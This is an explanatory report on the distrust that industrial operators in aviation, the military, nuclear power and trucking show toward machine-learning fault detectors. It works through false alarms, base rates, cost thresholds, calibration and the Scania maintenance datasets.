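# Why Industry Distrusts Data-Driven Fault Detection

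## How a fault detector decides, and what its two errors cost

Fault detection means trying to notice problems in a machine before it stops working. Aircraft, pipelines, wind turbines and power plants carry sensors for temperature, pressure, vibration and flow, which produce far more data than any staff could read. A fault detector checks this data automatically and raises an alarm when something seems wrong with the machine. Engineers now often build detectors with machine learning, using recordings of past operation to train a model that learns what normal looks like.

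Predictive maintenance, which means maintaining each machine according to its measured condition, is attractive mostly because it can save money. Repairing machines after they fail is expensive, and replacing parts on a fixed schedule discards parts that are still usable. But predictive maintenance only saves money if somebody acts on the alarms, and many operators hesitate to. They complain that alarms arrive without reasons or any stated uncertainty, that one missed fault can be a disaster, and that false alarms waste money and attention.

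*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an anomaly (a significant departure from normal), a fault (a departure beyond what is permitted) and a failure (a fault that permanently stops the machine from doing its job). Some of the difficulty arises because a learned detector picks up anomalies, while the operator wants to hear about faults, and many anomalies reflect only unusual weather or workload.

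### One reading, from sensor to alarm

On 9 June 2020, at 16:32, the control system of a wind turbine in south China reported that the main bearing was too hot. An inspection found serious damage to the bearing's rollers and raceways. Yan, Liu and colleagues later ran the turbine's records through a learned detector to see how much earlier it would have raised an alarm (*Wind Turbine Condition Monitoring Using the SSA-Optimized Self-Attention BiLSTM Network*, 2023).

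The chain starts with the sensor, which logged the bearing temperature every ten minutes. The second step is the normal-behaviour model, here a neural network that predicts what that temperature should be from 16 other measurements, including air temperature, wind speed and power output. Yan and colleagues trained it on a year of data from three healthy turbines at the same wind farm. On three other healthy turbines, its predictions were off by about a quarter of a degree on average.

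The residual is the difference between the model's prediction and the sensor's measurement. The researchers set a threshold of 2.13 °C based on the spread of residuals on healthy turbines, and the detector raises an alarm when a residual exceeds it.

On the damaged turbine, the residual stayed near zero until 5 June, then around 1 °C for almost three days. It crossed the threshold at 08:20 on 8 June, 32 hours before the turbine's own alarm went off, and had reached 7.66 °C by then. On a second turbine with a failing bearing, the lead was 40 hours. That is enough time to plan a repair, though two failures are a small sample. The threshold was also set from the same healthy recordings used to test it, so the result doesn't show how often this detector would raise false alarms on healthy turbines over a year or two.

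A detector that watches many sensors has to combine many residuals into one score before applying a threshold. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard method that accounts for how much each residual normally varies and how the residuals vary together. A small deviation in a very steady signal then raises the score more than the same deviation in a noisy one. Other detectors make no prediction and instead score how usual a reading is.

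### Why detectors learn from healthy machines

Learning from healthy data has become the predominant approach because there are seldom enough examples of faults to train a model to recognise them. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* that industrial machines are built to be reliable and can take months or years to degrade, so nearly all monitoring data comes from healthy operation. Maintenance makes examples scarcer still, because a part that a technician replaces in time leaves no recording of a failure.

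Labels are scarce too. Most public test data comes from laboratory rigs, where researchers damage a bearing on purpose and so know exactly when it was faulty. *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field* (2026) contrasts this with the records of an offshore oil field, which cover years of operation but have no fault labels. Somebody has to label healthy data as well. For the wind-turbine model described in *An Ensemble Learning Solution for Predictive Maintenance of Wind Turbines Main Bearing*, this meant a time-consuming search through work-order logs to exclude periods of faulty or abnormal running.

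The older alternative is a fixed limit, with an alarm that sounds above a set temperature. Its advantage is that everyone in the control room understands it. But a healthy bearing can run hot because the turbine is producing a lot of power, and a damaged one can stay under the limit on a cold, calm day. *Data-driven online monitoring of wind turbines* (2017) found no clear temperature limit that marked alarming behaviour in a turbine's generator. A normal-behaviour model avoids this problem by comparing the reading with the temperature expected under current conditions.

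A physics-based model makes the same comparison using equations that engineers write down. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a row of water tanks joined by valves. The flow between two tanks should equal the pressure difference divided by the resistance of the valve. If the measured flow differs, there is a residual, and the equation that failed points towards the faulty part. A learned model does not automatically provide this kind of reason. But writing such equations for a whole plant takes detailed knowledge and a lot of expensive labour. Learned models are cheaper to develop but, as Pashami and colleagues note, often come without performance guarantees.

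They also depend on the future looking like the training data. A new load, a change in control settings or ordinary wear can produce residuals that look just like those from a fault. Shi and colleagues tested five detectors on recordings from a water-treatment system. They set a threshold that 99% of the normal training readings stayed under, so about 1% of later normal readings should have crossed it. For four of the detectors, 78% to 80% did, and for the fifth, 1.3% did. The study was about attacks on control systems rather than mechanical faults, but these were false alarms on normal readings, and a maintenance crew would have faced just as many.

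### Two errors, one threshold

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm when there is no fault. A missed detection is a real fault for which no alarm came in time, so an alarm five minutes before the breakdown may well count as a miss. Missed detections lower recall, the share of real faults that the detector catches, and false alarms lower precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

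For a given model, moving the threshold makes one error less frequent and the other more frequent. Suppose the residuals of a healthy machine follow a bell curve around zero. Mohammadi and colleagues show how to set the threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, it sits at about 2.58 standard deviations either side of zero. If a fault then pushes the residual up by three standard deviations, about 66% of the readings from the faulty machine will cross the threshold. If the operator lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the threshold moves out to 3.29 standard deviations and the share of faulty readings that cross it drops to 39%.

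A 1% false alarm rate is high enough to make a lower one very tempting. A sensor that reports every ten minutes delivers 144 readings a day, so at 1% the detector raises between one and two false alarms a day for each signal it monitors.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (Spiegel, Mueller and colleagues at IBM, 2018) reports the same trade-off in real maintenance records. The model predicted which of 15,924 devices would fail in a given week. It had plenty of past failures to learn from, since about a third of the devices failed. It gave each device a score between 0 and 1. With a cutoff of 0.36, it caught 80% of the failures (roughly 4,400), but only 45% of its alarms were correct, and about 5,500 were false. With a cutoff of 0.62 and slightly different training settings, 64% of its alarms were correct and only about 1,000 were false, but it caught just 32% of the failures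 (about 1,700).

Improving both figures at once takes a better model or more informative sensors. No choice of threshold will do it.

### When faults are rare

In most plants, far fewer than a third of the machines are about to fail. The share of machines, or of moments, with a fault is called the base rate, and it has a surprisingly large effect on precision.

Take 1,000 machines, one of which is faulty. The detector catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of healthy machines. Over many such fleets the average outcome is:

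| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Healthy machines | 19.98 | 979.02 | 999 |

There are about 21 false alarms for each true one. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 0.95 true alarms divided by 20.93 total alarms, or about 4.5%. The detector is still right about 98% of the machines, the kind of figure used in sales brochures, but a detector that never sounded would be right about 99.9% of them.

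Raising recall would barely help, since precision would rise only to 4.8% even if the detector caught every fault. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For at least half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one healthy machine in a thousand, rather than 20. The base rate matters just as much. With ten faulty machines in the thousand, the same detector would have a precision of 32%, and with a hundred, 84%.

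People who are told that a detector catches 95% of faults tend to take an alarm to mean that a fault is 95% likely, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned of this in computer intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that his warning still applies. Plevris (2024) gives the same warning in *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* about systems that look for damage in photographs of bridges and buildings.

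So an operator who says that most of the alarms are false may be describing a detector that works exactly as specified.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Whether a precision of 4.5% is too low depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that the machine has a fault, given the data, C_false the cost of a false alarm, and C_miss the cost of a missed detection. For now, we assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

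If the operator acts, the action is wasted with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), and therefore

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This is a standard result of decision theory, which *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out for machine learning. If the two errors cost the same, the operator should act when a fault is more likely than not. If a miss costs much more, it makes sense to act even when there is probably no fault. For instance, the truck maker Scania has published figures in which a missed fault costs up to 50 times as much as a false alarm. At a ratio of 50, any fault probability above 1/51, or about 2%, justifies a check.

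Equivalently, an alarm is worth acting on if the cost ratio, C_miss divided by C_false, is larger than the number of false alarms per true one. That number is 21 in the example of the 1,000 machines, so checking every alarm saves money at a cost ratio of 50, but at a ratio of 10 the crew should ignore them all.

Correct decisions can also cost money, since a fault that the detector catches still needs repairing. Elkan advises measuring every cost from the same baseline, and the IBM case shows why. Spiegel and colleagues used costs that they call "realistic but artificial". A device that fails unexpectedly costs $99: $32 for handling the ticket, $51 for service and $16 for eight hours of downtime. A planned visit costs $55, for service and two hours of downtime, whether or not the device was about to fail. A visit is therefore worth it when 55 is less than 99 × p, or when p is above 56%. The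 simple rule gives the same answer if C_miss is the extra cost of missing a failure compared with catching it, which is $44. Setting C_miss to the full $99 would lower the threshold to 36% and send out too many technicians.

With a cutoff of 0.36, which the team picked using a standard measure that balances precision and recall, maintenance cost $107,404 a week more than waiting for devices to fail. The cutoff of 0.62, which they picked by cost, saved $21,483.

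Both of the rule's ingredients are hard to come by. Start with the costs:

- **A false alarm** costs the inspection, with its labour and travel, any production lost while the machine stands still, and any spare part fitted in place of one that had life left in it.
- **A missed detection** costs the breakdown, with its repairs, damage to neighbouring parts and a longer stoppage. In the worst cases it also costs injuries or deaths, pollution and the legal claims that follow.

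An operator can usually estimate the cost of an inspection but has to guess the cost of an explosion that has never happened at the site, and the threshold for acting on an alarm depends heavily on that guess. At a cost ratio of 20, the operator should act if the chance that the alarm is real is above 4.8%. At a ratio of 200, the threshold drops to 0.5%. Two sensible managers who assume different ratios could therefore reach opposite decisions about an alarm with a 4.5% chance of being real.

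False alarms can also reduce trust in the detector, which the formula leaves out. Plevris warns that if they come too often, decision-makers may lose confidence in the system and go back to manual inspection. Each false alarm then makes them a little less likely to respond to the next true one.

### Probabilities that mean what they say

The decision also requires p, the probability that the machine is faulty, which most detectors do not supply. A residual of 2.5 °C is not a probability. Knowing that only 1% of healthy readings are this extreme does not give p either, because p also depends on the base rate of faults and on how faulty machines behave.

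Some detectors do output a number between 0 and 1, but the cost rule only works if that number is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the alarms given a 20% chance of being real should turn out to be real. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and reproduce a table of rain forecasts from 1920. The 15 times the forecaster put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, it rained eight times (53%), so the forecasts in that range were a little too low.

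Showing this takes a long run of forecasts, which is difficult when machines almost never break. Many learning algorithms also state probabilities that are too extreme. The usual fix is to compare a model's scores with known outcomes on data held back from training, then adjust the scores. That requires labelled faults, and engineers trained on healthy data in the first place because they lacked them.

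Some of a fault detector's uncertainty comes from noise in the process or the sensors. This part, called aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much data one collects. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from conditions missing from the training data, such as a heatwave or a new fuel, and more varied data reduces it.

Mohammadi and colleagues estimate the two separately by training several neural networks on the same data. Each network predicts a value and how noisy that value should be. The average of the predicted noise measures the first kind of uncertainty, and the disagreement between the networks' predictions measures the second. In a toy demonstration, they trained ten networks on inputs between −2 and 2 and tested them from −3 to 3. The networks' predictions diverged outside the training range.

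The resulting detector has three possible outputs. If the networks disagree too much, it reports that conditions are out of range and gives no verdict. Otherwise it compares the residual with a threshold that widens when the process is noisy, and raises an alarm only if the residual exceeds that threshold. An operator needs to respond differently to a possible fault than to weather unlike any in the model's training data, but an ordinary detector sends the same alarm for both.

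### Explanations, and what people do with alarms

Even from a well-calibrated 20%, a technician cannot tell which panel to open. Here, an explanation means information shown with an alarm about what caused it, usually which sensors contributed and how much. Pashami and colleagues argue that the success of predictive maintenance depends much less on the accuracy of the alerts than on what operators do in response, and that operators need to understand what is happening and why in order to respond.

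A common tool is SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a detector's score averages 1 and is 6 today. SHAP might assign 3 of the extra 5 points to bearing temperature, 1.5 to oil pressure and 0.5 to everything else. Each input's share is how much the score changes when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. The shares describe only how the model reached its score. If a broken sensor reports a false temperature, SHAP will correctly attribute the high score to the temperature reading, even though the bearing may be fine.

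Researchers describe people's responses to alarms in terms of compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is staying at ease when it is silent. A technician who drives out to every flagged turbine but also keeps checking the unflagged ones shows high compliance and low reliance. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains that researchers define both terms only by observable behaviour, without assuming that trust causes it. The technician may be driving out only because the site's rules require it.

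## The reasons aircraft maintainers and nuclear plant operators give for holding back

In 2002, the US Department of Defense directed its armed services to adopt predictive maintenance. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that twenty years later the services still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Officials from all four services told GAO that maintenance crews were sometimes reluctant to act on predictions, partly because they doubted that these were right.

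This is fairly direct evidence of distrust, though it comes from officials describing their crews. GAO also covers any use of sensors and data analysis to decide when to make repairs, not just learned detectors.

Airlines seem keener. AIR International (2023), a trade magazine, described them as eager to invest, and regulators, repair companies, suppliers and manufacturers as difficult to win over. The argument was still going on in October 2026, when Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* described repair companies adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

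The fullest account for nuclear power comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) has a long chapter on what keeps machine learning out of nuclear plants. The US Department of Energy funded the work, and PSEG Nuclear, which runs reactors, took part. Everyone involved wanted the technology to succeed, so they had little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

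People in these industries give reasons that mostly concern the model, the data, the consequences of errors, or who is liable. A few of their reasons have little to do with the detector.

### Doubts about the model

In 2020 the US Navy began a pilot project on the destroyer USS Mason, in which software prompted the crew to carry out maintenance based on its predictions. The crew did not act on the prompts in the first demonstration. Navy officials told GAO that the sailors were sceptical because of several problems, including incorrect algorithms. For a second demonstration on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts.

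The Navy changed both things at once, so nobody can tell how much the coaching added. But some of the algorithms were wrong, so the crew's initial scepticism doesn't look merely copied from others.

False alarms have been a longer-running problem on Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter jet, which diagnoses its own faults. The Spokesman-Review reported that the diagnostic system raised one false alarm per hour in operational testing, against a requirement of one per 50 hours. If those are flight hours, an aircraft that flies 200 hours a year would produce about 200 false alarms instead of four. Lockheed Martin replied that almost 90% of the F-35's components perform better than required. That figure reflects how often parts break, and a reliable part can still set off false alarms.

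A watchdog group obtained a redacted version of the Pentagon's F-35 test report under the Freedom of Information Act, and it became public in November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024). Gizmodo's *AI Has Enshittified America’s Advanced Stealth Fighter* quotes the testers on ALIS, the system crews use to maintain the aircraft. Engineers had added software filters to screen out false alarms, but many still led to work orders with nothing to fix. Maintainers came to distrust ALIS and developed their own workarounds.

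DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon office that tests weapons, describes ALIS, the F-35's logistics system, as a large, distributed information system, though Gizmodo calls it an AI system. ALIS handles supplies and maintenance records as well as fault data. The F-35 is good evidence that constant false alarms damage a crew's trust, but it doesn't show that machine learning caused the false alarms.

Walker and colleagues write that people in nuclear plants do not base decisions on a single source of data, and that the industry's cautious culture leads to a lack of trust in predictive models in general. Learned models are also difficult to audit. Training involves chance, so two runs can produce different models, and engineers cannot easily trace how a model reaches a result.

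Choosing a simpler model may not solve this, because the plant may have to give up some accuracy to get a clearer explanation. Walker and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are the hardest to explain, while the easiest to explain, such as decision trees (chains of simple questions about the data), are the least accurate.

It is less clear that operators want to know how the algorithm works. As part of the project funded by the Energy Department, Walker and colleagues showed a version of their maintenance software to attendees at a 2023 conference on nuclear plant instrumentation and surveyed them about it. The responses suggested that people would be comfortable acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm if the software gave them enough information to trust it. People who try out new software at a conference are probably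 friendlier to it than a maintenance crew would be, so the survey is weak evidence of how many operators feel the same way.

People who ask for reasons may want an explanation or an interpretation. Walker and colleagues borrow the example of a car's "check engine" light to show the difference. The explanation might be that the car has detected a fault in the driving system. The interpretation, which the driver needs more urgently, is that the car should go to a mechanic.

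### Doubts about the data

A detector also reproduces faults in the records it is built from. On the F-35, each new version of the software or hardware tended to produce new false alarms, and the filters lagged behind the updates. Changed conditions caused the same problem for the water-treatment detectors that Shi and colleagues tested. Crews have to relearn which alarms to ignore after every update.

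The F-35's records also miss some of the resets that pilots may have to perform in flight when the jet's mission systems become unstable. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the 2025 fiscal year, reports that ALIS cannot log these resets automatically and that pilots have historically under-reported them. The reliability figures therefore look better than they should. Training a normal-behaviour model on these records would risk including unstable flights among the healthy ones. The test office has recommended that ODIN, the system replacing ALIS, record the resets automatically.

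Nuclear plants are short of digital data. The average US reactor was 41.6 years old when Walker and colleagues wrote, and much of the equipment dates from the 1970s and 1980s. Staff wrote some measurements down by hand and did not record others. Where digital data exists, plants guard it closely, and a written agreement to share it with researchers can take several months. Many developers train their models on simulated data instead, so operators have a fair reason to ask how those models will behave on a real pump.

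Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, add that nuclear plants share the general shortage of fault data. The data they do have spans several decades and was recorded at different time intervals and in different parts of the plant, so someone has to align it. In the paper's trial on the system that supplies cooling water to PSEG's plants, the temperature of a pump motor's bearing rose in summer and fell in winter. A model trained on only part of the year could easily flag a seasonal change as a fault.

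Collecting more data creates work and risk. The Navy told GAO that it had gone from one sensor reading an hour to one a second on some equipment, but ships have limited bandwidth for sending data ashore. Army maintainers did not have enough portable computers to download the data from their vehicles and aircraft. In a nuclear plant, connecting data streams that used to be separate gives attackers more ways in, and the regulator requires every plant to have an approved cybersecurity plan.

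### When the workshop finds nothing wrong

In aviation, a false alarm can lead a mechanic to remove a part and send it to a repair shop. If the shop tests the part and finds nothing wrong, it records the result as "no fault found". The removal, replacement, transport and testing all cost money but lead to no repair. In *Keeping the fleet flying* (2024), Airbus calls these cases costly and expects the knowledge of component makers such as Liebherr to reduce them by making its predictions more accurate.

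Miret Mora, quoted in AIR International, warned that predictive maintenance may raise the rate of "no fault found" results, because when a part is removed early, the shop cannot yet detect the problem. For example, a valve that would have failed in two months might pass every test today.

A shop record of "no fault found" can mean that the detector was wrong, or that it was right too early for the shop to confirm the fault. The record looks the same in both cases, so an airline that calculates precision from these records will count some correct alarms as false, and a detector that starts warning earlier may appear to get worse. Mechanics who repeatedly see this result would also learn to distrust the alarms, even when many of them are correct.

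Who pays for an unnecessary removal depends on the contract. An airline that pays for each shop visit bears the whole cost. If it instead pays a supplier a fixed rate per flight hour to maintain its parts, the supplier usually pays for the shop visit, and the airline pays only for the removal and any disruption.

This affects which alarms each party wants to act on. Suppose an unexpected failure costs the airline $20,000 in delays and an unnecessary removal costs $2,000. By the rule in the previous section, an airline that pays for everything should remove the part when the chance of a fault is above 2,000 / 22,000, or about 9%. If a supplier pays $1,500 of the removal cost, the airline's threshold falls to 500 / 20,500, or about 2.4%. The supplier pays most of the cost of each unnecessary removal and gains nothing from the delays the airline avoids, so it will want far fewer removals and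 may object to using the detector, even if it agrees with the airline about how good the detector is.

Military mechanics' main objection to predictive maintenance is the time it takes. The four services lost about 29,000 uniformed maintenance staff between 2007 and 2021, and officials told GAO that overburdened crews hesitate to work on something that isn't broken yet. At one site, staff complained that documenting predictive maintenance separately took time away from more urgent repairs.

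Even a correct prediction may be useless if no replacement part is available. When GAO visited, the Air Force had no additional spares to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker. The usual supply rules make this worse because units normally send in a worn part for overhaul when they collect a replacement, whereas a unit acting on a prediction wants the replacement while the old part is still on the aircraft.

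Crews need even more confidence before they skip work because a detector is silent. Officials told GAO that maintenance staff must be sure of the analysis if a service lengthens the interval between scheduled checks, and that nobody should set aside checks that are critical for safety. In the terms of the previous section, crews are reluctant to rely on the detector rather than to comply with it. Much of the promised saving comes from doing less scheduled work, so if a crew answers every alarm and also keeps to the old schedule, the detector mostly adds to its workload.

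Nuclear managers have trouble showing that fault detection saves money, because the investment comes first and the benefit of catching a fault early may appear months or years later. Walker and colleagues report mixed feelings in the industry about whether the benefits are worth the costs. They also summarise a survey by Hall and Joe, who asked people from utilities, vendors and research organisations in 2012 and again in 2022 about the obstacles to modernising control rooms. Cost was a leading concern in both years, and a greater one in 2022. Modernising a control room costs much more than a fault detector, but a plant has to fund both from the same budget.

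### Who answers for the decision

Operators of a US nuclear plant are licensed and legally responsible for running it, even when an algorithm guides their decisions. Walker and colleagues say this makes it very important for operators to understand how the algorithm reached its conclusion. They also note that some users do not want the responsibility of judging an AI system's output, and that it is unclear who would be responsible after an accident.

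An alarm without reasons puts the operator in an awkward position. Ignoring it leaves a record of the warning if the pump fails, and stopping the pump leaves a record of lost output if the shop finds nothing wrong. A high score from the model is a weak defence in either case.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, had not decided what evidence it would want about a model when Walker and colleagues reviewed its approach in 2023. Operators had to apply for a licence amendment to use AI in a safety-critical system. The NRC's strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 aimed mainly to prepare the agency to judge these applications by creating a decision framework, training staff and studying test cases. The framework was to cover data quality, bias, security, risk analysis, model maintenance, explainability and trustworthiness.

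The plan also links the level of scrutiny to how much of the decision the machine takes over:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI |
| 1 | People, with assistance from a machine |
| 2 | People, with recommendations from a machine |
| 3 | A machine, under human supervision |
| 4 | A machine alone |

Walker and colleagues expected their predictive maintenance tool to count as level 2, because a person checks each recommendation before anyone acts on it. That should mean less scrutiny from the regulator, because the human operator remains responsible. But it also leaves much of the work of questioning the model to an operator who may know little about machine learning.

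Fear of the regulator seems to have faded. In Hall and Joe's survey, the regulatory approval process was the biggest barrier in 2012, but by 2022 concern about it had dropped by 30% and it ranked among the lowest. The survey covered control rooms in general, and people may feel differently about a model that nobody can fully inspect.

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble, as adopted in 2024, gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example, so monitoring tools can count. A fault detector is probably covered if its failure would endanger people or property, but probably not if it only helps a crew schedule a bearing change. The makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep technical records, and design the system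 so that people can interpret its output and overrule it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

### Jobs and habits

Walker and colleagues point out that distrust of AI may come from fear of losing one's job rather than from anything about the application. Staffing policy in the armed forces creates a similar risk. It bases the number of maintainers partly on maintenance hours, so a unit that saves hours could lose people before it has cleared its backlog. The services have responded with temporary exemptions that let crews use the saved hours to catch up on other work.

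People also find an AI-guided replacement less suitable the more experience they have with the older system, according to Walker and colleagues. This is a problem because plants need those same people to test the new tool, and regulatory approval depends on them judging it favourably.

*Implementing Condition-Based Maintenance Plus as a Ground Maintenance Strategy* draws on interviews with fifteen experts on vehicle maintenance. It found that US Marine Corps units were still repairing vehicles on a schedule or after a breakdown, despite a 2020 order to introduce condition-based methods. The study attributes this to organisational inertia, including competing priorities, old processes and inspections.

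The crew of the USS Mason looked resistant to change but had received bad predictions, which is a good reason for vendors not to attribute all distrust to inertia.

### Fleets that do act on alarms

Many operators do use these tools. By 2022 United Airlines had combined the predictive alerts for its Boeing 737NG and Airbus A319 and A320 fleets on AVIATAR, a platform from the maintenance company Lufthansa Technik (RCR Wireless, 2022). Lufthansa Technik said more than 500 United aircraft were on the platform. United also connected the alerts to its maintenance logbook and technical manuals so that frontline staff would get instructions as well as a warning.

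Lufthansa Technik reports large benefits from its diagnostic tool for the engine bleed system, which draws hot compressed air from the engines. The system can fail in many ways, so a simple warning leaves the mechanic with a lot of searching. The tool combines readings from all the subsystems in a digital model to find the root cause. The company says in Aviation Week's *Predictive Maintenance’s Promise, Part 1* that this significantly reduced "no fault found" results, and that its A320 customers had 50% fewer cases of aircraft stuck on the ground and 30% fewer engine removals. These figures come from the seller, but they are some evidence that an alarm is more useful when it points to a cause.

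Boeing has dealt with false alarms by working with customers to adjust how often its health-monitoring service sends alerts and the logic behind them, aiming to make every alert useful. It has also removed suspect components early and taken them apart. A teardown can reveal wear that a routine shop test might miss, so it is a fairer check on an early alarm than a "no fault found" record.

The armed forces have had successes of their own, despite the general reluctance that GAO found. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a malfunction in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, and the Army believes the warning may have saved two lives. On the H-1 helicopters of the Navy and Marine Corps, crews replaced cracked or contaminated bearings before they failed, avoiding an estimated 29 emergency landings. On a B-1 bomber, data analysis located a shorted wire that maintenance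 staff could not find.

Episodes in which aircrew suffered from a lack of oxygen or a loss of cabin pressure rose from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017 across all variants of the Navy's F/A-18. After the Navy introduced a predictive maintenance tool for the aircraft in 2019, it reported that these episodes fell by about 80%. Crews had an obvious reason to comply in this case, because the people flying the aircraft were getting hurt.

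There is less evidence from nuclear plants. When Walker and colleagues wrote, plants were automating some maintenance tasks and exploring AI in systems that are not critical for safety. The cooling-water system in the Idaho trial is a sensible place to start because problems there mainly reduce the plant's electricity output.

None of this tells a sceptical mechanic how often the alarms are right. An emergency landing that did not happen is always partly a guess, and the successes come without a count of the false alarms that crews dealt with along the way. Military officials acknowledged to GAO that their examples came from limited experience and that they generally had no measures for evaluating predictive maintenance. GAO made four recommendations to each service, and by January 2026 the services had carried out nine of the sixteen:

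| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one body in charge | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Write an implementation plan | Done | Open | Done | Done |
| Set measures and goals for results | Open | Open | Done | Open |
| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Done | Open |

Six of the seven open items concern measuring results, and only the Navy has finished that part. The measures GAO lists for the Navy include maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. These would show whether maintenance as a whole is improving, but not precision, meaning how many of the earlier alarms were correct. A mechanic would need to know that when deciding whether to open up a working gearbox.

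## Scania trucks: a missed fault priced at up to 50 times a false alarm

The armed forces asked crews to act on predictions that hardly anyone had scored against real outcomes. The Swedish truck maker Scania has made such scoring possible for some of its vehicles by publishing sensor data from tens of thousands of trucks, a record of which ones failed, and a price for each kind of error. Manufacturers usually keep this data private, partly because it reveals how often their parts fail.

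Anyone can use these prices to calculate whether a detector would have saved money. The comparison should include two policies that need no detector, checking no trucks and checking every truck. Scania released data for research competitions in 2016 and 2024. Learned detectors easily beat both policies on the 2016 data, but on the 2024 data some did no better than checking every truck.

### The air-pressure system

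Heavy trucks use compressed air for braking and changing gear. In Stockholm University's *IDA 2016 Challenge*, researchers tried to predict which trucks faced imminent failure of one component in the system that supplies this air. They could train their models on 60,000 trucks, 1,000 of which had the fault, so the models learned from both faulty and healthy trucks. They then had to classify another 16,000 trucks without seeing the answers.

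Scania's *IDA2016Challenge* (2017) sets the cost of an unnecessary check by a workshop mechanic at 10 and the cost of missing a faulty truck, which may then break down, at 500. Correct decisions cost nothing, so the 500 is best read as the extra cost of missing a fault compared with catching it. The dataset gives no currency, and although *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (2024) adds dollar signs, only the ratio of the two costs affects decisions.

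Of the 16,000 test trucks, 375 had the fault and 15,625 did not. The two simple policies and the top three entries compare as follows:

| Policy | Needless checks | Missed faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check no trucks | 0 | 375 | 187,500 |
| Check every truck | 15,625 | 0 | 156,250 |
| Costa and Nascimento (winners) | 542 | 9 | 9,920 |
| Gondek, Hafner and Sampson | 490 | 12 | 10,900 |
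| Garnaik and colleagues | 398 | 15 | 11,480 |

The winning detector cut the cost by about 94% compared with checking every truck. It also made the most errors of the three, 551 against 413 for the third-placed entry. Only 40% of its alarms were correct, compared with 47% for third place. It won because it missed six fewer faults than the third-placed entry, which at these prices outweighs 144 more false alarms.

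At these prices, a check is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above about 2%, as explained in the first section. In the test data 2.3% of trucks had the fault, so even a truck picked at random was just worth checking. In the training data only 1.7% had it, so checking no trucks would have cost less (500,000) than checking all of them (590,000). Without a detector, whether it is better to check every truck or none depends on a small difference in the fault rate.

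The winning detector's advantage over checking no trucks hardly depends on the exact prices. With its decisions unchanged, checking no trucks would be cheaper only if a needless check cost more than about 338, or two thirds as much as a missed fault.

A bigger worry is that the dataset does not show how common the fault is among trucks on the road. Scania's experts selected the data, and the "healthy" trucks had all suffered failures too, but of parts unrelated to the air-pressure system. The winning detector flagged 3.5% of the trucks without the fault. In a fleet where one truck in 1,000 had the fault, the detector would cause about 35 needless checks per 1,000 trucks. Those checks would cost 347, less than the average of 488 the detector would save by catching faults. If only one truck in 2,000 had the fault, the needless checks would cost more than the detector saved.

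### Component X

In *SCANIA Component X dataset* (2024), Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues released data on an engine part that Scania has not named. The data cover 33,641 trucks, 5,045 of them set aside for testing. Each test truck's record stops at a random moment, as it would for a truck still in use, and a model has to predict how close the part is to failing.

There are five possible answers, measured in time steps, and the dataset does not reveal how long a step is. Trucks more than 48 steps from failure count as healthy. The table shows how many test trucks were really in each group, and what each possible prediction costs:

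| Actual steps to failure | Test trucks | Predicted over 48 | Predicted 24–48 | Predicted 12–24 | Predicted 6–12 | Predicted under 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 48 (healthy) | 4,903 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 24–48 | 26 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 12–24 | 15 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 6–12 | 41 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 |
| Under 6 | 60 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The prices in the top row are for an unnecessary workshop check. Those from 200 to 500 are for missing a faulty truck or raising the alarm too late, which can lead to a breakdown or an expensive change to the customer's transport plans.

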